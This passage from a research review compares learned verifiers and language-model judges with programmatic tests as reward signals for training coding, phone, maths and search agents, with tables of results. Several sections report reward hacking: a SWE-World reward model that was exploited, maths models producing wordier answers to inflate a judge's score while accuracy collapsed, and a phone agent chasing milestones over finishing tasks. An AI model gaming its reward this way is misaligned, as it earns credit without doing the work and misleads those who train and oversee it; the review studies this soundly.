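To train their verifier, SWE-RM, Shum and colleagues had several models, including Claude Sonnet 4, attempt issues from four public collections. They gathered more than 400,000 trajectories and kept about 100,000. SWE-RM reads up to 256,000 tokens, which is long enough for every trajectory they tested. With the limit of about 32,000 tokens that earlier verifiers had, it could have scored only 12.5% of those trajectories.

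A verifier trained on test results could, in principle, be more accurate than the tests. Suppose the test for the leap-day issue rejects a correct patch because its error message is worded differently. The verifier has no access to the tests and scores the patch by how similar attempts usually fared, so it may correctly accept the patch. Shum and colleagues expect a large and varied dataset to average out such mistakes. They also dropped issues that no attempt had solved, because the tests for those are often too strict. But if the tests are wrong in the same way on many issues, for instance by passing patches that break something no test covers, the verifier will learn the same error.

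For reinforcement learning, they started every agent from the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which they had already fine-tuned on agent trajectories. The agent made 16 attempts at each issue, with up to 100 turns per attempt. They trained it with Group Sequence Policy Optimization, a variant of GRPO that uses the same advantage formula but limits how far the probability of a whole attempt can move, instead of limiting each token separately. Only the reward differed between the four arms:

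- **Tests only.** The reward depends on whether the patch passes the fail-to-pass tests.
- **Verifier only.** The reward comes from SWE-RM's score.
- **Both.** The reward is the hybrid that adds SWE-RM's score to a base set by the tests.
- **Poorly calibrated verifier.** The reward comes from a weaker verifier, which learned from 5,000 trajectories from a single collection.

An invented group of four finished attempts shows how differently the first three rewards can treat the same work:

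| Attempt | Tests | Verifier's score | Advantage, tests only | Advantage, verifier only | Advantage, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 0.8 | +1.00 | +1.10 | +1.23 |
| 2 | Pass | 0.4 | +1.00 | −0.37 | +0.61 |
| 3 | Fail | 0.7 | −1.00 | +0.73 | −0.46 |
| 4 | Fail | 0.1 | −1.00 | −1.46 | −1.38 |

The verifier's reward alone pushes the agent away from attempt 2, which passed the tests, and towards attempt 3, which failed them. With both the verifier and test rewards, attempt 2 scores higher than attempt 3.

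### What the four agents could do

On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained on both rewards resolved 54.8% of issues in single attempts, compared with 51.8% for the agent trained on tests alone, a gap of 15 issues out of 500. This is the experiment's best-known result, but it comes from combining the two rewards, and the tests still account for most of the difference in combined reward between a successful attempt and a failed one.

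The paper plots the verifier-only agent's progress on this benchmark but gives no final score in the text. That agent learned faster at first than the one trained on tests, then converged less well and ended below the agent trained on both. Shum and colleagues attribute the fast start to the verifier's continuous scores and the weak finish to its mistakes. This seems plausible. Early in training, it helps to know which of sixteen poor attempts was least bad. Later, when more attempts are nearly right, the reward has to distinguish correct patches from close misses, which the verifier does less reliably.

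They also tested all four agents on other benchmarks, with these success rates in per cent:

| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Verifier only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

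The verifier-only agent was within half a point of the tests-only agent on the first three benchmarks and 1.3 points ahead on Terminal-Bench, which covers general command-line work. These gaps are too small to favour either reward. The agent trained on both rewards led the tests-only agent by 1.5 to 2.5 points on all four benchmarks, so its lead on SWE-bench Verified is probably not just luck.

Compared with training on tests, the poorly calibrated verifier hurt results far more than the good one helped. On Terminal-Bench, the agent trained with it solved half as many tasks as the agent trained on tests. This verifier was about as good as SWE-RM at picking the best of several attempts, but it was worse at telling successes from failures, and its scores matched real success rates less closely. The table doesn't include the agent before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether the bad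 verifier made the agent worse or only failed to improve it.

The comparison between the verifier and the tests may overstate how well SWE-RM would work on a new repository with no tests, which is where researchers would most want to use it. The agents trained on issues from SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench, and SWE-RM's training data included attempts at issues from the same two collections. SWE-RM may therefore have been trained on labelled attempts at some of the issues it was scoring.

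The other reason is that some of the combined reward's three-point gain may come from teaching the agent to finish, which a program can check without a verifier. The combined reward subtracts half a point for unfinished attempts, while Shum and colleagues describe the tests-only signal as 0 or 1.

### A second comparison of tests with tests plus a judge

In *SWE-TRACE*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) also found that adding a judge to the tests helps by a similar amount. Their judge scores each finished attempt against a checklist written for that issue. The checklist names the files and functions the agent should look at, the kind of edit it should make and a reasonable number of steps. It also deducts points for bad habits such as rerunning the same tests without changing anything.

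The judge's score *s* lies between 0 and 1, and a constant γ between 0.5 and 1 keeps passes and failures apart:

- reward for a failed attempt = (1 − γ) × s
- reward for a passing attempt = γ + (1 − γ) × s

If γ is 0.8, for example, failures earn between 0 and 0.2 and passes earn between 0.8 and 1. The judge's score can therefore distinguish two passing attempts by how efficiently the agent worked.

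Han and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 with GRPO. For each size, the tests-only agent and the agent with the added judge started from the same checkpoint. The last column gives the average number of tokens the agent used per issue:

| Model and training | Resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified | Tokens per issue |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, before reinforcement learning | 37.8% | |
| 4B, tests only | 36.2% | 29,800 |
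| 4B, tests plus judge | 38.9% | 26,800 |
| 30B, before reinforcement learning | 59.2% | |
| 30B, tests only | 61.1% | 30,600 |
| 30B, tests plus judge | 63.5% | 27,600 |

The judge added 2.7 points for the small model and 2.4 for the large one, close to the 3-point gain that Shum and colleagues found. The agents also used about 10% fewer tokens, as expected from a reward that favours short, orderly work.

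Training on tests alone lowered the small model's resolve rate by 1.6 points from its starting score, so most of the judge's 2.7-point lead comes from avoiding that loss. Training on tests alone improved the large model, and adding the judge more than doubled the gain. Han and colleagues did not train an agent on the judge's score alone, so their experiment supports combining the two but can't show whether the tests were still necessary.

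### How often verifiers disagree with the tests

A learned verifier could safely replace the tests if it were nearly always right, but current ones are wrong quite often. SWE-RM's AUC was between 0.748 and 0.783 on attempts by three different agents, so given one successful and one failed attempt, it scored the failed one higher about a quarter of the time.

Even this AUC may overstate the verifier's value for training. Shum and colleagues calculated it over attempts at all 500 issues together, so a verifier can score well partly by recognising which issues are easy. In reinforcement learning, the agent's advantages depend only on how the verifier ranks attempts at the same issue.

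Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-Critix*, trained another 30-billion-parameter verifier and tested it on 43,445 attempts. Its training had two stages:

1. GPT-5.5 compared one successful and one failed attempt at the same issue and explained what had made the difference. The verifier learned to imitate these explanations, which come before its YES or NO.
2. The verifier then judged many more attempts, earning +1 when it agreed with the tests and −1 when it did not, and GRPO trained it on that reward.

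The base model accepted almost everything, rejecting only 51 of 14,704 failed attempts. Its accuracy rose from 57% to 66% after the first stage and to 78% after the second.

However, 66% of the attempts in the test set were successful, so a verifier that always said YES would also score 66%. The finished verifier does better than that, but it still accepts 36% of failed attempts. On attempts at issues from R2E-Gym, its accuracy was 62%, below the 68% it would have scored by always saying YES. Hu and Chong suggest that there was too little R2E-Gym data in training.

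These errors would matter more when training an agent that often fails. If the agent solved one issue in four, more than half of the attempts this verifier accepted would be failures. Hu and Chong list training an agent on the verifier's verdicts as future work.

All their trajectories also came from one model in one agent scaffold, and they left out any longer than 64,000 tokens. An agent's behaviour changes during training, so its attempts may look less and less like those the verifier was trained on.

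### Scoring attempts before they end

In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent without running any tests during reinforcement learning, and it did slightly better than one trained on test results. Their method stops every attempt after a fixed number of turns. A language model then scores the unfinished work against criteria for that issue, such as whether the agent has reproduced the bug or recovered from a wrong idea.

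The criteria come from test results. For each training issue, the researchers collected earlier attempts and their test outcomes, and a strong model wrote criteria that separated the successes from the failures. They kept new criteria only if they ranked the attempts more accurately than the previous version, then adjusted each criterion's weight. Adjusting the weights alone raised the share of held-out pairs ordered correctly from 66.4% to 72.9%.

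They also took two precautions against noisy scores. They discarded any group of attempts that the judge labeled too similar to tell apart or gave nearly equal scores, and sampled another. They also subtracted the group's mean score without dividing by the standard deviation, so small differences between scores led to small updates.

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 9B on three splits of SWE-bench Verified, each with 250 issues for training and 200 others for testing. On average, the judge-trained agent resolved 51.6% of the held-out issues and the test-trained agent 49.7%, a difference of about four issues in 200, which the researchers call small. The clearer benefit was that the agent and judge together used 52.7% fewer tokens during training.

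In these experiments, the judge ranked a pair of attempts in the same order as the tests only about 60% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. From that accuracy, one would expect a much weaker agent than the one trained with this judge. Perhaps the criteria reward good working habits that lead to success on other issues, even when they don't predict the result of a particular attempt. The two agents' training also differed in more than the reward, because one trained on complete attempts and the other only on the opening turns.

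This comes closer than SWE-RM to replacing tests with a judge, but it needs test results for every issue the agent trains on. Yao and colleagues first tried having a fairly weak model write the criteria without those results, and training on the resulting reward did not match training on tests. They think a stronger model, or one trained specifically to judge unfinished attempts, might succeed without test results.

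### Simulating the computer as well as the tests

An agent trained on SWE-RM's scores still needs a container, because it runs commands while it works. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the container with language models that predict what would have happened inside it.

In the leap-day example, the agent might open the parser's source file, edit a line, run a short script that parses 29 February and then submit its patch. Their system handles these actions in three ways:

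- **Reading and editing files.** A simple sandbox carries out these actions for real. They need no installed dependencies, and a model that invented a file's contents would mislead the agent badly.
- **Running code.** A transition model reads the command, the code and the agent's changes so far. It then predicts the printed output, any error messages and the exit code.
- **Testing the final patch.** A reward model reads the patch and the source code of the tests, reasons about what would happen, and writes a test report. For the leap-day patch, the report might list the new test and the 40 old ones as passed. The reward is 1 if the model predicts that every required test passes, and 0 otherwise.

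Both models also receive the developers' reference patch, which the agent never gets. Unlike SWE-RM, which can score an attempt at an issue with no tests and no known fix, the reward model needs both and only saves the work of running the tests.

Sun and colleagues trained the two models on records of agents working in real containers. For each example, a larger model received the true output and wrote reasoning that led to it, as if it did not know the output. A language-model judge then filtered out reasoning that gave the answer away. The reward model trained on 21,000 examples, half successes and half failures.

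They checked its predictions against real test runs on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model predicting the test result | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1, not specially trained | 74.0% | 70.9% | 89.1% |
| GLM-4.7, not specially trained | 76.8% | 76.3% | 83.6% |
| SWE-World's reward model, 32B | 75.4% | 77.9% | 77.0% |
| SWE-World's reward model, 72B | 77.0% | 78.0% | 80.7% |

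Even when given the tests and the correct fix, the best model was wrong about 23% of the time. Special training mainly made the models less lenient, and the larger trained model was barely more accurate than GLM-4.7. Reinforcement learning used the 32B version, whose figures imply that it rejects about 23% of correct patches and accepts about 27% of incorrect ones.

The simulated command output is also imperfect. MiniMax-M2.1 resolved 68.4% of SWE-bench Verified issues in real containers, 60.2% when the 72B transition model supplied the output, and 55.2% when the 32B version did.

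### Simulated training and the missing arm

Sun and colleagues ran a good control for the imitation part of their method. They had the same expert agents produce two sets of 5,700 trajectories, one in real containers and the other in the simulation, and fine-tuned the same model on each. The model trained on the simulated set resolved 52.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, and the one trained on the real set resolved 51.4%. The four-issue difference is noise, so the simulation was about as good as real containers for imitation training.

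However, reward-model errors do less harm in imitation learning than in reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, the reward model only filters finished trajectories, so each one it wrongly keeps gives the agent a single flawed demonstration, produced by a capable model. In reinforcement learning, the agent generates its own attempts and can drift towards whatever the reward model wrongly accepts.

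The later training stage used four attempts at each issue and a version of GRPO that compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other three. If all four patches were wrong and the reward model's errors were independent, it would accept at least one of them about 70% of the time. A single accepted failure would get an advantage of +1 and the other three −0.33 each, while real tests would have given all four zero.

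Despite this, reinforcement learning improved the agents. The 32B agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 52.0% to 55.0% in the results table (the text gives 54.8%). A 4B agent's score rose from 25.6% to 30.0%. These scores come from real tests, so the agents must have learned something useful from the simulated reward. An earlier reward model that gave its verdict without written reasoning led to reward hacking.

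Sun and colleagues did not train the same starting model with real containers and real tests, so the three-point gain doesn't show whether simulation works less well than real tests, which might have added one point or six. They do compare their agent with FrogBoss-32B, which another team trained with real execution, and conclude that theirs is significantly better. But FrogBoss resolved 54.6%, so the difference is one or two issues out of 500, and the two agents also learned from different data.

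The control was feasible because all the issues in the reinforcement-learning stage came from R2E-Gym, SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench, which come with containers. Sun and colleagues also collected 16,600 new issues from 3,763 repositories without building any containers, which is the best argument for their approach. But they included these issues only in the pool for imitation, not for reinforcement learning, so the effect of a simulated reward where real tests are unavailable is still unknown.

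Their highest figure, 68.2%, needs more caution. For that result, the agent attempts each issue eight times and the reward model chooses one attempt. The reward model's input includes the reference patch and the hidden tests, which nobody has for a new bug. Sun and colleagues also say they generated the attempts with the transition model, whose input includes the reference patch too, so its simulated output could have given the agent hints. If so, the hints may also have raised the single-attempt figure of 55.0%, where the same analysis starts.

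### Predicting whether a script will run

*PIPER* (Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues, 2025) used a judge to predict the result of a different programmatic check. Its model reads information about a Python repository and writes a script to install everything the repository needs. The model replies only once and gets no feedback, so it isn't an agent in the sense used here, but the reward works the same way as SWE-World's.

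The real check runs the script in a container, then uses a program called Pyright to look for imports that don't resolve. The script succeeds if it exits without an error and Pyright finds no missing imports. In training, GPT-4.1 reads the script and predicts both results. The reward is:

- −1 if the model wrote no script
- 0 if GPT-4.1 predicts that the script will fail with an error
- 1 − (predicted missing imports ÷ 100) otherwise, with a minimum of 0

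A script that GPT-4.1 predicts will leave 12 imports missing earns 0.88, although the real check would fail it. The finer scale lets the model being trained learn from scripts that nearly work, but it also gives them almost full marks.

Some mistakes are easier for a judge to predict than others. Of 40 GPT-4o scripts that Kovrigin and colleagues examined, four had syntax errors, which a judge can find by reading. In ten cases, the repository used packages that its configuration files didn't mention, which a judge would have to know the code base to notice. Giving the judge more information about the repository, or tools to explore it, made no noticeable difference to the trained model.

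The researchers used the real check to score the final results on 329 repositories, averaged over five runs. The starting model, Qwen3-8B, set up 2.6 of them. Reinforcement learning on the judge's predictions raised this to 11.8, imitating a larger model raised it to 13.0, and doing both raised it to 19. The judged reward also helped on the 96 repositories kept out of training, where the figures were 0.2, 3.8, 3.2 and 5.2, in the same order.

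The gains barely carried over to longer tasks. On Terminal-Bench, where the model has to act over many steps, the starting model solved 8 of 80 tasks when given ten tries at each. It solved 9 after reinforcement learning alone and 4 after both kinds of training.

Kovrigin and colleagues did not train a copy of the model on feedback from real execution, though they write that it would probably have led to further gains. They chose the judge to avoid running hundreds of containers in parallel. Their reinforcement learning used 2,880 scripts, 64 in each of 45 steps. Evaluating one model five times on 329 repositories took 1,645 real runs, so training on real execution would have needed fewer runs than evaluating two models.

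## Does a judge help when the programmatic check still decides success?

Adding a judge to test-based rewards improved software agents by two to three points in studies by Shum and colleagues and by Han and colleagues. In both designs, every attempt that passes the tests scores above every attempt that fails, and the judge only ranks attempts with the same result, which limits the damage a bad judge can do. Hu and colleagues see training for graphical-interface agents moving towards layered rewards like these.

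### An agent that ranks its own failures

Wu and colleagues, who use the model in training as its own judge, call their method Behavioral Self-Rewarding. The model makes eight attempts at an issue, and the method ranks those with the same test result in five steps:

1. A program removes the model's reasoning from each record, keeps its actions and shortens long outputs.
2. The model reads two records alongside the issue and the developers' reference patch. It picks the better attempt and marks its preference as slight, clear or strong. For eight failures it makes 20 of the 28 possible comparisons, pairing attempts with similar results so far, as in a Swiss chess tournament.
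3. A Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn the results of paired contests into ratings, gives each attempt a score.
4. A dead zone sets the bonus to zero for attempts close to the group's average.
5. The remaining attempts get a bonus or penalty of at most 0.15.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that attempt A beats attempt B depends only on the gap between their scores:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

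A gap of 0.8, for example, means A should win about 69% of the time. The fitting procedure finds the scores that best match all the comparisons, and counts a strong preference three times as heavily as a slight one. It also penalises large scores, since an attempt that won every comparison would otherwise get an infinite score.

Suppose all eight attempts at the leap-day issue fail. The best one found the line that decides leap years but broke another date, while the worst edited an unrelated file and never ran any code. These are invented scores, with the rest worked out using Wu and colleagues' settings:

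| Attempt | Bradley-Terry score | Standardised score | After the dead zone | Bonus | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.73 | 0.99 | +0.150 | +0.171 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.45 | +0.073 | +0.084 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.1 | −0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.3 | −0.37 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | −0.8 | −0.99 | −0.75 | −0.097 | −0.111 |
| 8 | −1.2 | −1.48 | −0.96 | −0.127 | −0.145 |

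The standardised score is the Bradley-Terry score divided by the group's standard deviation, 0.81. Standardised scores between −0.5 and 0.5 fall in the dead zone and become zero. For the others, the method subtracts 0.5 from the absolute value, divides by a softness setting of 0.5 and applies tanh, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. It then centres the four nonzero values on zero, divides them by the largest and multiplies by 0.15. With tests alone, all eight attempts would have had an advantage of zero.

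Wu and colleagues calculate the advantage as an attempt's reward minus the average reward of the other seven, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. A single success among eight attempts gets an advantage of +1 from the tests, so the largest advantage in the all-fail group is about a sixth of that. Ordinary GRPO would rescale the same bonuses to +1.84, +0.90, −1.18 and −1.55, even if the bonus were capped at 0.015 instead of 0.15. A cap on the bonus therefore limits the judge's influence in an all-fail group only if the training method doesn't rescale each group.

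### Keeping every pass above every failure

The method limits how far the judge can move the reward, by a0 for failures and a1 for passes. Failed attempts earn between −a0 and a0, and passing ones earn between 1 − a1 and 1 + a1. Every pass therefore earns more than every failure as long as a0 + a1 is below 1. With limits of 0.6 and 0.5, a failure the judge rated highly could earn 0.6 while a pass it rated poorly earned 0.5. Wu and colleagues use 0.15 for failures and 0 for passes, which leaves a gap of at least 0.85.

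Training can still encourage some failures even when it keeps this order. If one attempt in eight passes, a failure with the full bonus of 0.15 gets an advantage of about +0.03, compared with −0.14 from tests alone. If two pass, the same failure gets −0.11.

The dead zone also gives limited protection against noisy preferences, which still push the model. Because the method standardises scores within each group, it treats eight almost identical failures much like eight very different ones, and the largest bonus or penalty is nearly always the full 0.15. An exception occurs when one attempt stands out and the other seven tie exactly. Only the standout's score then survives the dead zone, and centring that single value on zero removes its bonus. Exact ties should be rare, since every comparison must have a winner.

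### What self-ranking added to the tests

Wu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 on 4,578 tasks from R2E-Gym, once with tests alone and once with self-ranking of failures. These are their single-attempt success rates, in per cent. SWE-bench-Live Lite is a set of 300 newer issues:

| Model and training steps | Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench-Live Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, 270 steps | Tests | 31.0 ± 0.5 | 7.1 ± 0.2 |
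| 14B, 270 steps | Tests plus self-ranking | 33.2 ± 1.4 | 8.7 ± 0.9 |
| 14B, 400 steps | Tests | 32.1 ± 1.1 | 6.3 ± 0.3 |
| 14B, 400 steps | Tests plus self-ranking | 34.7 ± 1.0 | 8.1 ± 1.0 |
| 32B, 270 steps | Tests | 34.4 ± 1.7 | 7.7 ± 0.9 |
| 32B, 270 steps | Tests plus self-ranking | 35.5 ± 0.8 | 8.6 ± 0.5 |

Self-ranking scored higher in all nine comparisons. Its lead was 1.1 to 2.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, but only two to four successes in 267 attempts in the three comparisons on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The consistency is encouraging, but the nine comparisons come from at most three pairs of trained agents.

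The ± figures are standard deviations over three evaluations of the same trained agent. They measure how much the score varies between evaluations, but not how much it would change if Wu and colleagues trained the agent again. Each training run took six to eight days, on 64 processors for the smaller model, so repeats would take a lot of compute. The 1.1-point gain for the larger model could easily be noise.

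Self-ranking made training take about 20% longer. Training longer with tests alone doesn't seem to be a substitute, because the 14B agent with self-ranking did better after 270 steps than the tests-only agent did after 400.

The most useful control replaced the rankings with random bonuses of up to the same size. The agent trained this way scored 30.9%, against 31.0% for tests alone and 33.2% for self-ranking. The share of issues it solved at least once in three tries fell from 45.0% to 42.8%. So the rankings have to contain information to produce the gain, and just updating the agent on groups where every attempt failed isn't enough.

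Ranking only the failures worked best:

| Attempts that the model ranks | Single-attempt success | Solved at least once in three tries |
|---|---|---|
| None (tests alone) | 31.0% | 45.0% |
| Passes only | 32.0% | 44.0% |
| Passes and failures | 33.1% | 44.6% |
| Failures only | 33.2% | 46.6% |

Ranking the passing attempts as well as the failing ones took more comparisons and brought no improvement. This makes sense for an agent that fails about two-thirds of the time, since it has far more failures to learn from. Wu and colleagues ran this comparison on SWE-bench Verified, which they also used for their main results, so choosing the best variant there may slightly overstate the method's benefit. The SWE-bench-Live results don't have this problem.

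The rankings are rough. Every ten training steps, Wu and colleagues had a stronger model, Kimi K2.5, judge 200 of the same pairs. Agreement, measured by F1 averaged over the two possible answers, was generally between 0.6 and 0.7 and fell somewhat late in training. Guessing would give about 0.5. Two simpler ways of using the model as its own judge, scoring a whole group at once or checking each attempt against a list of criteria, gave no clear improvement in early trials.

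Some of the gain may depend on the reference patch, since knowing where the bug is makes it much easier to see which failed attempt was heading the right way. Wu and colleagues give no result for a judge without the patch. The method currently needs both tests and a known fix for every training issue.

### The same idea in mathematics

Two experiments on mathematics problems test similar designs more thoroughly, because the runs are cheaper and include conditions that software-agent experiments usually leave out. They are weaker evidence about agents, because the models write a single answer and use no tools.

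*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) combines a program that checks the final answer with a reward model that scores the whole solution. On problems that are easy to check, its method, HERO, gives wrong answers a reward between −0.05 and 0.05 and right answers a reward between 0.95 and 1.05. The lowest-scoring answer in each set gets the bottom of the range and the highest-scoring gets the top, so two wrong answers with almost the same score can still get −0.05 and 0.05.

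They trained Qwen3-4B with each reward alone and with both. One set of training problems had answers that the program could match easily. The other had answers in awkward formats, which the program often rejected even when they were right. These are average scores on four benchmarks with easily checked answers:

| Reward used in training | Trained on easily checked problems | Trained on hard-to-check problems |
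|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| Reward model only | 56.4% | 55.1% |
| Program only | 58.3% | 47.4% |
| Both, with HERO | 62.0% | 56.8% |

When the programmatic check was reliable, training on it produced a better model than training on the judge, and adding the judge gained another 3.7 points. When the check often rejected correct answers, training on it alone did not help, and most of the improvement came from the judge. HERO can rank a correct answer that the check rejected above the wrong ones. This could matter for web agents, since Lù and colleagues found that the programmatic checks missed about 44% of real successes.

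The ordering rule mattered too. Training on a plain weighted sum of the two rewards gave scores between 55.9% and 58.7%, at best 0.4 points above training with the program alone. Grading wrong answers helped more than grading right ones, as Wu and colleagues also found. The model reached 61.4% when only wrong answers received graded scores, against 59.4% in what appears to be the arm that graded only right ones.

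HERO also multiplies all the rewards in a group by a weight that rises when the reward model's scores vary more. Tao and colleagues credit this weight with a gain from 60.8% to 62.0%. The gain is hard to explain, because multiplying a whole group's rewards by the same number changes nothing in ordinary GRPO. It may be noise, or their version of GRPO may differ from the usual one.

*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the judge to rank only the correct answers. The method is meant for models that have become good at their training problems. As Qwen2.5-7B improved, the share of its answers with an advantage of zero rose from about 40% to 69%, because more groups of answers were entirely correct.

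PAPO calculates two advantages and adds them. One compares right and wrong answers across the whole group, as in GRPO. The other compares the judge's scores among the right answers only. Suppose five of eight answers are right, and the judge gives four of them 1 and the fifth 0.5:

| Answer | Advantage from the check | Advantage from the judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four right answers scored 1 | +0.77 | +0.50 | +1.27 |
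| One right answer scored 0.5 | +0.77 | −2.00 | −1.23 |
| Three wrong answers | −1.29 | 0 | −1.29 |

The training program pushes the model away from the weaker correct answer almost as hard as from the wrong ones. In a group of eight, a right answer always stays just above a wrong one, but in a larger group it may fall below. For example, if 11 of 16 answers are right and one of the 11 scores lower than the others, that answer gets an advantage of −2.49, while each wrong answer gets −1.48. So even if the rewards rank every right answer above every wrong one, the advantages may not when the two parts of the reward are rescaled separately.

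The method still worked well with groups of eight. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.3% with PAPO and 46.3% with the check alone. PAPO did better in 28 of 30 comparisons across models and benchmarks. Multiplying the two rewards together, so that wrong answers always earned zero, gave only 46.7%. Replacing the judge's scores with random ones gave worse results than the check alone, consistent with Wu and colleagues' control. The judge here also saw a reference solution.

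PAPO is consistent with the finding that ranking failures helps most, because Tan and colleagues never let the judge grade wrong answers. A judge probably helps in groups where the check gives every attempt the same score. Those are mostly groups of failures for an agent that solves a third of its tasks, and mostly groups of successes for a model that has nearly mastered its training set.

### Adding step rewards to AndroidWorld's rules

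For phone tasks, researchers have used judges to reward individual steps while AndroidWorld's rules decide whether the task succeeded. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to write the milestones, which are the key steps in a task. When an attempt passes the rules' check, GPT-4o lists the key steps in that attempt, such as opening the search page and then selecting the right note. If the agent later finds a shorter route, GPT-4o revises the list.

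During training, a small text-embedding model checks whether each action matches the next milestone. GPT-4o never decides whether an attempt succeeded. In a successful attempt, only steps that reach a milestone earn a bonus. In a failed attempt, every step earns credit for the share of milestones reached, and the matching steps earn more. A failed attempt that reached three of four milestones earns more than a failed attempt that reached none.

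Hao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *StainFlow*, later tested several kinds of step reward on the same benchmark, including their own version of the milestone method. These are the shares of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks that the agents solved:

| Starting model | Untrained | Rules only | With a judge of single steps | With milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (Zheng and colleagues) | 18.1% | 26.7% | 27.5% | 31.0% |
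| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (Zheng and colleagues) | 32.8% | 39.7% | 36.2% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (Hao and colleagues) | 48.3% | 54.3% | 56.0% | 57.8% |

The milestones added 4.3 points, or five tasks, in both of Zheng and colleagues' comparisons and 3.5 points in the other team's. The judge that scored single steps was much less reliable, and with the 7B model it did worse than the rules alone. In the first two rows, that judge was GPT-4o with a fixed weight of 0.3, which suggests that its scores were added to the rules rather than replacing them. In the last row, it was a specialised model.

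Removing the partial credit for failed attempts hurt the milestone method more than any other change. Increasing the bonus weight from 0 to 0.3 raised the 7B agent's success rate from 39.7% to 44.0%, but the rate fell at 0.9, probably because the agent prioritized milestones over finishing the task.

On MobileMiniWob++, a set of small web tasks the agents hadn't trained on, rules alone cut the 7B agent's success rate from 57.6% to 51.1%, while milestones raised it to 61.1%. Wan and colleagues saw something similar on Impress, where script rewards taught the agent things that didn't transfer. But both rewards helped the 3B model.

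Hao and colleagues' own method tracks the things a task mentions, such as a contact's name or a date. A verifier model detects when each one appears or changes on screen and checks whether that was real progress. The agent trained with this reward solved 62.3% of the tasks, about nine percentage points more than the agent trained on rules alone. OS-Themis, used here only to reward milestones, reached up to 60.3%. In Wan and colleagues' desktop experiment, the same starting model did worse when trained with OS-Themis instead of the scripts. The environments differ, and so does the way OS-Themis supplied the reward, but the contrast fits the view that a judge can help when added to a programmatic check even if it would be a poor replacement for one.

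Hao and colleagues are less strict than Wu and colleagues about ranking passes above failures. They add half of a step's standardised score to the attempt's advantage from the rules. If half of a group succeeds, the rules give +1 to every step of a successful attempt and −1 to every step of a failed one. A step in a failed attempt that scores more than two standard deviations above average can then outrank a very bad step in a successful one. This is deliberate, since a successful attempt may contain wasted clicks, but it means the verifier's mistakes can do more harm.

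Their training and test tasks also came from the same templates, with different random details, so the gains show that judges help agents improve at kinds of task they have practised. Shang and colleagues found that adding SeekJudge's step scores to the scripts gave only a one-point gain on desktop tasks.

### Taking the check away

Both mathematics experiments include an arm trained on the judge alone, which shows how much the programmatic check contributed. In Tan and colleagues' judge-only run, the model's accuracy rose to 44.0% over the first 300 steps. Its answers then kept getting longer because the judge gave wordy answers higher scores. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps while the judge's reward climbed to its maximum. Accuracy did not collapse with PAPO, which gave wrong answers no reward from the judge.

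Tao and colleagues saw the same pattern on hard-to-check problems. Accuracy on a standard test fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero at step 150, while the reward kept rising. The same reward model caused no collapse on easily checked problems.

Training on a judge alone doesn't always lead to a collapse. Agents trained only on SeekJudge or SWE-RM did about as well as agents trained on scripts or tests, or better. Those runs used different judges and tasks, so we can't tell from them which property of a judge prevents a collapse.

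Wu and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether a judge could replace the tests either. Their judge is always told whether the tests passed, so it never has to distinguish success from failure, which would be the main job of a replacement. The method also doesn't save any test runs. It comes closest to replacing the tests in groups where every attempt fails, because the model's own preferences then supply the whole training signal. The random-bonus control shows that those preferences help, but the same agent also learned from mixed groups, where the tests decided which attempts to reinforce. Training a third agent on the same comparisons without any test results would show how much of the gain depends on the tests.

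## What happens on search and tool-calling tasks?

Search agents are the easiest agents to reward with a program, because many of their training questions have short known answers that the program can compare with the agent's answer. String comparison is crude, and in the two experiments that trained the same search agent both ways, a judge produced the better agent. But both judges had the reference answer and only had to decide whether the agent's answer meant the same thing. No published experiment appears to have trained one copy of an agent that calls tools on a user's behalf, such as a customer-service agent, on a database check and another copy on a judge.

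### What the programs compare

*Beyond Outcome Reward (2025)* defines the usual exact-match reward for search agents. A program standardizes the agent's answer and every accepted reference answer, for instance by lowercasing them and removing punctuation. The reward is 1 if the agent's answer then matches a reference exactly, and 0 otherwise.

Other researchers reward word overlap, which is the F1 score applied to words. *ZeroSearch* (2025) gives the formula:

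overlap = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the agent's answer + words in the reference)

A looser check, cover exact match, accepts any answer that contains the reference somewhere.

Two questions from *MMSearch-R1* (2025) show how these rewards go wrong. Its agent answers questions about pictures by searching the web. One picture shows a lunar rover, and the question is on which day of 2024 NASA announced the project's cancellation. The agent found the date and answered "July 17", but the reference is "07-17". Another picture shows the Battle of Flodden, and GPT-4o, answering without a search, called it the Battle of Agincourt. The last answer in this table is invented:

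| Reference | Answer | Correct? | Exact match | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 07-17 | July 17 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Battle of Flodden | Battle of Agincourt | No | 0 | 0.67 |
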